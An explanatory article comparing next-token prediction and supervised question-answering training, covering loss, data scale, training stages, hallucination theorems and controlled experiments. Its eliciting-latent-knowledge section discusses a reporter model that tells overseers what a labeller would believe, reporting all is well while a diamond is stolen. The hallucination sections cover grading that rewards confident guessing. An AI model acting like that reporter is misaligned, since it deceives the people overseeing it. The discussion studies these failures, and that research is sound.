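# Next-Token Prediction and Supervised Question-Answering Training: How They Differ and What Each Teaches a Language Model

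## Two ways to train a language model

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until it gives high probability to the continuations in the training data. In next-token prediction, the data can be almost any text, and the right continuation is whatever came next in that text. In supervised question-answering training, the data are questions paired with reference answers, which the dataset marks as correct, and only the answers count toward the model's score.

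Nearly every chatbot in use has been trained with both next-token prediction and supervised question-answering. The two methods score the model with the same formula, but developers put different things into it, as a single line of text can show.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Common words are usually a single token, while rare ones are split into several. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

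Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Write $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ for everything before it and $\theta$ for the parameters. The model is then a conditional probability distribution, $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, and multiplying its values along a text of $n$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

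The same multiplication, applied to the tokens that follow a question, gives the probability of an answer. So a next-token predictor assigns a probability to every possible answer, even if no one trained it to answer questions. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Training also needs a number for how badly the model did. Both objectives use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target, averaged over targets:

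$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions included in the loss, and the target at each position is the token that appears there in the data. In examples from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a probability of 0.5 on the target gives a loss of about 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.605. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. After each batch of text, an optimizer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

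Since the training software already has the complete text, the model can process all positions in one pass. A mask hides later tokens from earlier positions, so the prediction for the fourth token depends only on the first three. A five-token text yields four targets.

### One line, scored twice

A tokenizer might cut the string "Q: What is the capital of Australia? A: Canberra" into twelve tokens. The first token, "Q", has nothing before it, so it serves only as context. The table lists the other eleven, with probabilities invented for illustration.

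| Text so far ends in | Target | Probability | Loss | Next-token prediction | Answer-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | : | 0.60 | 0.51 | scored | left out |
| Q: | What | 0.20 | 1.61 | scored | left out |
| What | is | 0.30 | 1.20 | scored | left out |
| is | the | 0.50 | 0.69 | scored | left out |
| the | capital | 0.02 | 3.91 | scored | left out |
| capital | of | 0.90 | 0.11 | scored | left out |
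| of | Australia | 0.01 | 4.61 | scored | left out |
| Australia | ? | 0.90 | 0.11 | scored | left out |
| ? | A | 0.50 | 0.69 | scored | left out |
| A | : | 0.98 | 0.02 | scored | left out |
| A: | Canberra | 0.50 | 0.69 | scored | scored |

Next-token prediction averages the loss over all eleven rows, which gives about 1.29. Answer-only loss is cross-entropy on the answer tokens alone, so it uses only the bottom row, which gives 0.69. The model still receives the question as context, but errors in predicting the question don't add to the loss.

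In this example, "Canberra" accounts for about a twentieth of the total next-token loss. Most of the rest comes from "capital" and "Australia", two tokens that nobody could have guessed with confidence. A model can lower that part of its loss only by getting better at predicting what people ask about, which is different from learning the answer.

The bottom row is the same in both columns. Radford and colleagues pointed out more generally that the supervised objective is the next-token objective evaluated on a subset of the sequence. They inferred that a perfect next-token predictor would also minimise the supervised loss. In their preliminary experiments, however, on data laid out for the purpose, learning was much slower without explicit supervision.

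### Where the target comes from, and who vouches for it

Training that uses the same formula can still differ in three ways. The first is where the target comes from. In next-token prediction, it comes from the text. For example, the token after "capital" is "of" because that is the next word in the sentence. This is called self-supervised training because nobody has to label anything. In supervised training, somebody writes or selects the answer. The second difference is which tokens count, as shown in the last two columns of the table. The third is whether anyone vouches for the target as correct.

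Suppose a forum page has the same line but ends it with "Sydney". Next-token prediction uses "Sydney" as the target, so a training step on that page raises the probability of "Sydney" and lowers that of "Canberra". The loss is the same even if the writer was joking. A set of reference answers, or answer key, should exclude that line because someone has checked and approved the answer.

Supervised training treats the approved answer as correct, even when it is mistaken. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented *SQuAD*, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which paid online workers marked the answers. They checked 192 examples by hand and classed 6.1% as ambiguous, because they disagreed with the marked answer or the question had no unique one.

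These three differences can occur separately. A developer can train on every token of a carefully checked answer key, including the questions, or apply answer-only loss to unchecked answers. Ordinary web text also contains many questions followed by correct answers. So when a model behaves differently after question-answering training, the cause might be the approved targets, the narrower set of scored tokens, or the different form and subject matter of the new data.

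### How much data each objective can use

Next-token prediction can use text such as court records, source code, recipes and arguments, because the target for each prediction is the next token in the text. Question-answering training needs someone who knows or can find the answer to each question.

Developers discard most of the web before training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are fully public. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering them and removing duplicates. Their filters remove documents for problems like spam, repetition and the wrong language, so a document full of false statements in good English can pass.

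*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that around 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text are good enough for training. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of 2024 continued. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the two models of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, each equal to about a tenth of the estimated stock.

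SQuAD shows how much supervised question-answering data costs to collect. It has 107,785 questions on 536 articles, almost a hundred times as many as earlier hand-made datasets of its type. Workers earned $9 an hour and were told to spend four minutes on each paragraph, asking up to five questions and highlighting the answers. For 23,215 paragraphs, that comes to about 1,550 hours and $14,000, or 13 cents a question, not including the cost of collecting additional answers to the test questions.

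Thirteen cents buys only a few tokens, because the answers are short. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) puts the average SQuAD answer at 3.0 tokens, so the 87,000 training questions have roughly 260,000 answer tokens in total. The larger DeepSeek model had more than a hundred million times as many tokens to predict. At SQuAD's rates, an answer key with that many scored tokens would cost about $1.4 trillion. SQuAD is also an easy case, since the answer is always in the paragraph and the worker only needs to read. Questions in organic chemistry or tax law would have to be answered by people who know those subjects.

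Counting tokens somewhat overstates the gap, because much of a web page is boilerplate or easy to predict, and a token from a checked answer may teach the model more about the question than a thousand tokens of unrelated text. But the gap is still many orders of magnitude, even with a generous allowance for this.

### From SQuAD to instruction tuning

As was typical of the period, researchers collected SQuAD as a single dataset, trained a system on part of it and tested the system on the rest. The system answered each question by selecting a span of words from the paragraph rather than writing its own answer. The most commonly reported score, F1, measured how much the selected words overlapped with the reference answer. The logistic regression model of Rajpurkar and colleagues scored 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for people. Neural networks soon outperformed that model, but each was specialized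 for the format of its own dataset and might do well there by using shortcuts that didn't work elsewhere.

GPT-2, by contrast, was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The text came from pages linked on Reddit that had received at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that somebody found them worthwhile. Radford and colleagues then tested the model on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage. They gave it the passage, the conversation so far and the characters "A:", and let it continue. It scored 55 F1, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had been trained on CoQA's more than 127,000 question-answer pairs.

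GPT-2's score on CoQA was well below the human score of about 89, which the best supervised system of the time nearly matched. The researchers found that GPT-2 often followed a simple rule, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Without a passage, it did far worse. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset, even with example questions and answers in the prompt, while systems that could search documents managed 30 to 50%. Still, GPT-2 was trained without reference answers, and its ability grew with size, since the smallest version had not beaten a 1% baseline.

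*UnifiedQA* combined the two approaches. Khashabi and colleagues took T5, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a large body of text, and continued its training on eight question-answering datasets together. The datasets came in four formats: answers copied from a passage, answers in free wording, multiple choice, and yes or no. The researchers converted all of them to plain text, with the question as input and the answer as output, and no label for the format. The resulting model did about as well as eight models trained on individual datasets, and it also handled datasets it had not trained on. The skill that question-answering training built on was evidently not specific to any one format.

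Instruction tuning extends the mixture beyond question answering. As Sebastian Raschka describes it, each training example pairs an instruction with a desired response, and a single dataset may include extraction, rewriting, classification and question answering. Many implementations compute the loss only on the response, which is the same as answer-only loss, though the responses can be several pages long.

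### The order of training today

A current model is trained on these objectives in sequence. The first and longest stage is pretraining, which is mostly next-token prediction on a very large body of text and produces a base model. Everything after that is called post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the base model trains on prompts paired with desired responses. Reinforcement learning follows. In one common form, the model attempts a problem and receives a reward when its final answer passes a check.

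*Olmo 3* shows the relative scale of the training stages. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective data in a stage called midtraining, then on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents. Supervised fine-tuning of the version that reasons step by step used about 2.3 million examples. That version then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. The base stages took about 47 of the larger model's 56 days of training.

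Other developers vary the later steps. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to match their output probabilities. NVIDIA did something similar for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), after pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. The batch sizes and sequence lengths that NVIDIA published for supervised fine-tuning imply about 70 billion tokens, including prompts, or roughly a third of one percent of the pretraining total. That is far more than SQuAD, and people did not write most of it. In both the NVIDIA and the Olmo projects, other language models produced a large share of the responses. Software now often checks the answers too. For some of the Olmo coding problems, the researchers kept a response only if it passed tests that a different model had written.

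The stages have also become less distinct, because pretraining data now includes question-answer text. Of the 100 billion tokens in *Olmo 3*'s midtraining data, about 14 billion are machine-written questions and answers, including multiple-choice items that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit posts and comments. Another 5 billion come from Flan, a collection first built for instruction tuning. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts whole pretraining collections into instruction-answer pairs, about 300 billion tokens in the larger case. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests prompts for rewriting web pages, including one that asks for a table followed by a question and answer about it. The best recipe was used to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

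Such data raises test scores. In a trial run of 100 billion tokens on an earlier model, NVIDIA's researchers added synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of public datasets. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average in mathematics barely moved, from 87.6 to 87.9. It is hard to tell from this how much of the gain came from learning science and how much from practice with the format. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-answer data out of their first stage partly because it has an outsized effect on evaluations and can hide the effect of other sources. But it still influenced that stage indirectly, because the classifier that ranked web pages by quality was trained on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-2, or small models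 trained for the purpose, therefore give clearer evidence of what predicting found text teaches by itself than the base models of 2026 do.

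## What each objective rewards, in theory

One way to compare two training objectives is to work out what a model would do if training drove its loss as low as possible. Next-token prediction and supervised question-answering training both use cross-entropy loss, so the same derivation covers both. It assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and has unlimited data.

### The lowest possible loss

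Take one context, such as the line "Q: What is the capital of Australia? A:", and treat each city name as a single token. Let $q(y)$ be the share of cases in the training data where $y$ follows this context, and let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for $y$. The average loss in this context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

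The entropy measures how varied the continuations in the data are, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the data. Because $\log z$ is never more than $z-1$, the negative of the KL divergence is at most $\sum_y (p(y)-q(y))$, which is at most zero. The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. So the lowest loss any model can reach is the entropy, and a model reaches it only by matching the shares in the data.

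The two objectives differ in what $q$ stands for. In next-token prediction, it is the distribution of what writers write next in that context, and in supervised question-answering training, it is the distribution of reference answers. The derivation does not depend on whether $y$ is true.

Suppose 60% of writers answer the question with Sydney, 35% with Canberra and 5% with Melbourne (these figures are invented). The table gives four models' average loss on those writers' pages and their loss against an answer key that lists Canberra, both in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

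| Model | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Loss on the web pages | Loss on the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the writers' shares | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Nearly certain of Sydney | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 4.61 |
| Nearly certain of Canberra | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Treats all three alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The model in the first row is the best next-token predictor, but its top choice, Sydney, is wrong. Software that always picks this model's most probable token will answer Sydney every time, while software that samples from the probabilities will answer Canberra about one time in three. The model that is nearly certain of the right answer has the highest loss on the web pages. A model that is nearly certain of the popular answer also has a higher loss than one that matches how often each answer appears on the pages, because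 the loss depends on the probabilities and not just on their order. When scored against the answer key, the best predictor of the web pages does only slightly better than a model that gives all three cities equal probability.

Training on the answer key instead leads the model to give Canberra a probability of 100%, with a loss of zero. If 97 of a hundred answer keys said Canberra and three said Sydney, the best model would give Sydney a probability of 3%.

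### How the context changes the prediction

The models in the table are given only the question. Suppose that 11 of every 100 pages with this question have the heading "Exam answer key", and that ten of those answer Canberra and one, written as a joke, answers Sydney. When the heading is in the context, the best next-token predictor gives Canberra a probability of 10/11, or 91%, and its loss against the answer key falls from 1.05 nats to 0.10. The same model can also make the best prediction for the other 89 pages, where the probability of Canberra is 25/89, or 28%.

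The remark by Radford and colleagues about perfect next-token predictors therefore applies only to answers that are part of the text being predicted. A perfect predictor of web pages won't generally match an answer key if nothing in the context indicates that an answer key follows.

Supervised question-answering training with answer-only loss is mathematically next-token prediction on answers written by a small and fairly careful group of people. The model learns to predict what those people would write, just as a model trained on web pages learns to predict what web writers would write. The answer writers are right more often than the web writers, but a model must still repeat their mistakes to reach the lowest loss.

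### The truth and what the labeller would say

Developers who train a model on an answer key usually hope that it will give true answers to other questions too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained why even a fully correct key can't guarantee this. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. One part predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the reference answers by watching videos, sticking to simple cases where they can be confident.

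Two different reporters would fit those answers. The "direct translator" takes the prediction model's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. As long as the person is right, the two give identical answers and have identical loss. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear which reporter would result from gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the parameters. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

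For a smaller version of the problem, suppose someone knows the capitals of 99 countries but thinks Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. The rules "give the capital" and "give what this person thinks is the capital" fit their answer key equally well if it leaves out Turkey, but the second fits better if the key includes all 100 countries. If each rule puts 99% probability on its answer and 1% on the most likely alternative, the truthful rule has an average loss of 0.056 nats on the full key, and the other rule has 0.010.

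*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own picture of the world. One theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, such as always mistaking the largest city for the capital. A model that earns the highest possible score in all circumstances must then give the answers that this evaluator believes, so it is dishonest.

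Another theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that do equally well in training, it may produce an honest model or a simulator of the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data fit both a model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

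The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. A more hopeful theorem in the paper shows that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Correct feedback therefore pushes a model toward honesty wherever someone can provide it.

Some proposals try to reward the direct translator in other ways. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of entries to a contest on the problem, describes a proposal that compares two situations with the same camera picture. The diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But answers can depend on what is really happening and still be wrong, so this reward alone doesn't single out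 the direct translator.

The loss in next-token prediction on web pages unambiguously measures how well the model predicts what the writer wrote. The difficulty comes when someone treats the prediction as an answer to a question.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

In the capital-city example, the model's mistake comes from the writers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pretrained model would still produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, if the writers never made mistakes.

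This needs proof, because some models never produce a falsehood. Examples are a model that always outputs "I don't know" and one that recites a random training document. Both predict new text poorly. The ideal predictor of error-free text would also make no errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. A real model learns from a limited sample, which in pretraining contains only valid examples and no false statements labelled as false.

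The proof compares generating text with an ordinary supervised task that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the examples in this task are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are picked at random from all plausible errors. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this after a fashion. It counts a statement as valid if its probability for that statement is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of examples that it classifies wrongly. Then

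$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, concerns the statements above the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives them and their actual share of the training distribution.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and the proof takes each in turn:

- **Errors above the threshold.** Each of these makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is over twice as much.
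- **Valid statements below the threshold.** If these make up a share $b$ of real text, they are $b/2$ of the classification task. The model's own total probability below the threshold must also be about $b$, give or take $\delta$. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must fall on errors.

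A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the examples and $\delta$ is close to zero, it must give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

### Calibration as a consequence of the loss

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and minimising cross-entropy tends to make it small. Suppose we multiply a trained model's probability for every statement above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. At $s=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is the model's total probability for those statements minus their actual share, so its size is $\delta$. If the slope isn't zero, a slight change in $s$ would lower the loss. So if a model has reached a minimum of the loss and is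 flexible enough to make this adjustment, its $\delta$ is near zero.

A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, the match between confidence and how often one is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 35% of the days they give a 35% chance of rain. The ideal predictor is fully calibrated because its probabilities equal the shares in the data, and base models are often measured to be close to calibrated. But calibration requires very little knowledge, since a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

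A model can be calibrated to its training text without being calibrated to the truth. The model that gives Sydney 60% is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of web pages, even though Sydney is not the capital. For factual questions, the two kinds of calibration roughly coincide only if the text is free of errors, which Kalai and colleagues assume.

### Facts that appear only once

The size of the error now depends on how hard it is to tell valid statements from invalid ones. A model can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn one from a text that states it. To estimate how many such facts the training data leave out, Kalai and colleagues used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being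 a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full theorem subtracts $\delta$, 2/364 and $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ from the lower bound, where $N$ is the number of training examples, and the result holds with 99% probability. With a million examples, the last term is 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed floor is about 8% instead of 20%. With 100 million examples, the floor is 18%.

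The theorem allows for training text in which some writers say "I don't know". Such text is of limited help, because a model that copies it will abstain about as often as the writers did, and that rate depends on what they knew, not on what the model has learned.

Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training data, so the floor on their error rate is zero, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. The invented figures for Australia overstate such errors. Errors that writers repeat are a separate cause of model mistakes, which the paper lists under "garbage in, garbage out" but does not analyze formally.

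### Whether a model can avoid such errors

Since calibration leads to errors, a model might avoid them by being uncalibrated. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) examined this possibility using the mathematical framework of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala that proved a simpler version of the result on facts seen once. "Innovation" is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Das and Srivastava proved that a model with any innovation will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model without innovation can't hallucinate, because the framework treats everything in the training data as true.

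That result relies on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model that had learned to add would still do no better than chance on a sum missing from its training data. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for arithmetic or anything else where one can work out new truths from known ones.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model. Its main proof lists all models and all questions, pairs each model with a question, and defines the right answer to that question as something other than the model's output. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The paper also uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this correctly in every case, so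 a model that always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often.

Kalai and colleagues disagree, arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two sides differ mostly on what counts as a failure. In the halting proof, the model has only two possible outputs, and neither is "I don't know". Both sides can agree that no model answers every question correctly. The distinction matters to a person relying on the model because a false answer usually does more harm than no answer.

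### Marking answers like an exam

The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives one reason a model that can say "I don't know" may still guess. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

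Marking that penalises errors changes this. If an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected scores for two levels of confidence.

| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays above | 20% confidence | 80% confidence | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
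| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that because developers compare models and training methods by their scores, they have a reason not to adopt a method that makes a model more honest about its uncertainty, since it can lower the model's score. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that the model can adjust to it, as students do in exams that announce negative marking.

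Cross-entropy loss on an answer key rewards a model for matching its probabilities to its evidence, so an answer that the evidence supports at 20% should get a probability of 20%. Under exam marking, the best strategy is to always give the most likely answer, because the expected score is the chance that the chosen answer is right. The same is true in any training that uses such marks as rewards. Supervised question-answering training can also produce a model that always guesses, but for a different reason. If the answer key never contains "I don't know", a model that copies the key's distribution won't abstain either.

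Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question included a penalty of one point for errors, the same method raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. Without this method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

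The experiment shows that changing the marking scheme can reverse the judgment of a method, but not that marking schemes caused the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues also point out that users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers.

The blog post *Paper close reading* raises several doubts about the 2025 version, although its author got only as far as the introduction. One is that the argument covers only cases where the model is uncertain. People and programs that grade answers can also be fooled, so training may reward a plausible falsehood even when the model has the information to answer correctly. The exam argument does not address this labeller problem because it assumes the grades are correct.

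The post's author also wonders why hallucination rates have fallen at leading developers while their benchmark scores kept rising. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they didn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had made up three dates in three attempts. The *Nature* version acknowledges that rates have dropped substantially, and higher accuracy leaves fewer questions to guess at. Still, the drop suggests that test scores are only one of the pressures on developers. In the post's trials, DeepSeek's newer model still invented a date, but it stopped when the prompt explicitly said it could answer that it didn't know. That fits the proposal to state the rules in the question.

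### What the optimum leaves open

These results describe the lowest loss or the highest score, and real models reach neither. One reason is that a model's design limits what it can represent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", but if it starts with "He", it should end with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so however much data the model is trained on, it gives the same probabilities for both and is wrong at least half the time.

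The training data are also limited. The derivation takes the shares $q$ as given for every context, but most passages of more than a few dozen words occur only once in the data, so the one continuation observed has a share of 100%. A model that matched these shares exactly would have memorised its training text, and it would have no shares to match for a new passage. It has to generalise from similar passages, and the loss on the training text doesn't determine how.

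In the capital-city example, one model might store separate figures for how often each city follows the question, with and without the heading "Exam answer key". Another might store the fact that Canberra is the capital, along with estimates of how often different kinds of writers get it wrong. Both could give the probabilities worked out above and so have the same loss. They could still differ on a question that appeared on no page, such as which city an ambassador to Australia is likely to live in.

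Friedl and colleagues' theorem about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training assumes that the training method favors no such model over another. Actual training does favor some, because the architecture, starting parameters and optimizer make some solutions easier to reach than others. Finding out which ones takes experiments.

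## Experiments that change only the training target

To see what a training target teaches, researchers can train two models from random starting parameters on the same examples and change only the target. Such models are small and their data are usually artificial, but no earlier training can affect the result.

### Scoring every token or only the answer

Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 125 million parameters) on question-answer data, varying only whether the loss covered every token or just the answer. Their main test was PrOntoQA, a dataset about made-up creatures. Each example lists a couple of dozen facts, such as "Felpuses are not fast" and "Fae is a felpus", and then asks whether a statement such as "Fae is fast" is true or false, so guessing gets half of them right. With 500,000 training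 examples, the model trained only on answers improved quickly and then stalled at around 80%. The model trained on every token improved more slowly but reached 100%.

Results on two altered versions of the dataset suggest what the answer-only model had learned. In the first, each training question always has the same answer, whatever facts precede it, and the test set pairs those questions with facts that make the opposite answer correct. The answer-only model scored close to 100% on this test early in training, but its accuracy soon fell as it memorised which answer went with which question. The next-token model stayed near 100% for much longer. In the second version, the test questions use names and properties that don't appear in any training question. On questions that took one step of reasoning, the next-token model scored nearly 100% and the answer-only model about 70%. Both models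 struggled with questions that took two steps.

On text classification, such as sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, the two losses did about equally well, and answer-only loss was sometimes a little faster. When Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2, the model learned PrOntoQA much faster with answer-only loss, and next-token loss had almost no advantage left. This agrees with the common practice of using answer-only loss for fine-tuning.

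They also fine-tuned models already trained on PrOntoQA with each loss, using a related dataset with questions such as whether Fae is fast or shy, where the answer is the word "fast" or "shy". The next-token model was more accurate at first, but both ended at a similar accuracy. The next-token model also forgot more of the original task. Some of this forgetting was in the answer format, since the model had started to answer true-or-false questions with words like "shy".

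### Why scoring the question might help

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. The creature in a made-up question is unpredictable, so the loss on the tokens that name it pushes the parameters in directions that vary from batch to batch and have little to do with the answer. Noise can help a network generalise by making it harder to settle on a solution that depends on very exact parameter values, as memorised answers may. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is thought to work partly for this reason.

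Some of their results fit this account. In one test, they trained models on about 800,000 sums, of which 1,000 or 2,000 had answers that were off by 50. The answer-only model memorised the wrong answers within 100 passes through the data, while the next-token model took longer to memorise them and reached a higher accuracy on correct sums. In another test, they shifted the parameters of trained models in random directions. If noise had led next-token training to a more robust solution, the loss of the next-token models should have risen less than that of the answer-only models. It clearly rose less on an artificial number task, but the difference was much harder to see on the reasoning datasets.

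The benefit could also come from predicting the facts and the question, which may teach a model something useful, such as keeping track of which creature has which property. Another possibility is that next-token loss helps by giving the answer little weight, since the answer is a single token among a few hundred. A model that fits the answers slowly may also be slow to memorise them.

The number task helps to separate these explanations. Each sequence has a number, two letters and many random filler numbers. Each letter stands for a shift: A adds 5, B adds 1, C subtracts 2 and D subtracts 8. The answer applies both shifts to the number, except that the training data deliberately subtract 6 for "CD" instead of 10. The pair "DC" never appears in training. Given 65 and "DC", a model that has learned the separate shifts gives 55, while a model that treats "DC" like "CD" gives 59. Next-token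 training moved models toward 55, more reliably in deeper models. The filler is random, so predicting it can't have taught the model anything about the shifts. Useful practice may still matter in PrOntoQA, but it doesn't explain this result.

In the most informative run, Lin and colleagues first trained models on the question text with the answers left out of the loss, then switched to answer-only loss. These models also reached 100% on PrOntoQA and learned the separate shifts in the number task. In the second stage, the answer had its full weight and the question text contributed no noise, so neither dilution nor noise has to be present while the model learns to answer. It seems more likely that the first stage gives the parameters a better starting point. That would also explain why including the question in the loss did not help a pretrained GPT-2, which already had a good starting point.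 Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that smaller starting parameters lead a model toward the rule rather than the exception. Training on unpredictable text may do something similar, although that is a guess.

The researchers switched dropout off in the reasoning tasks to keep other sources of noise out of the comparison, so they tested answer-only loss without a standard remedy for memorising. Adding dropout might close some of the gap, which limits the practical lesson of these experiments.

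### A task where scoring the question hurts

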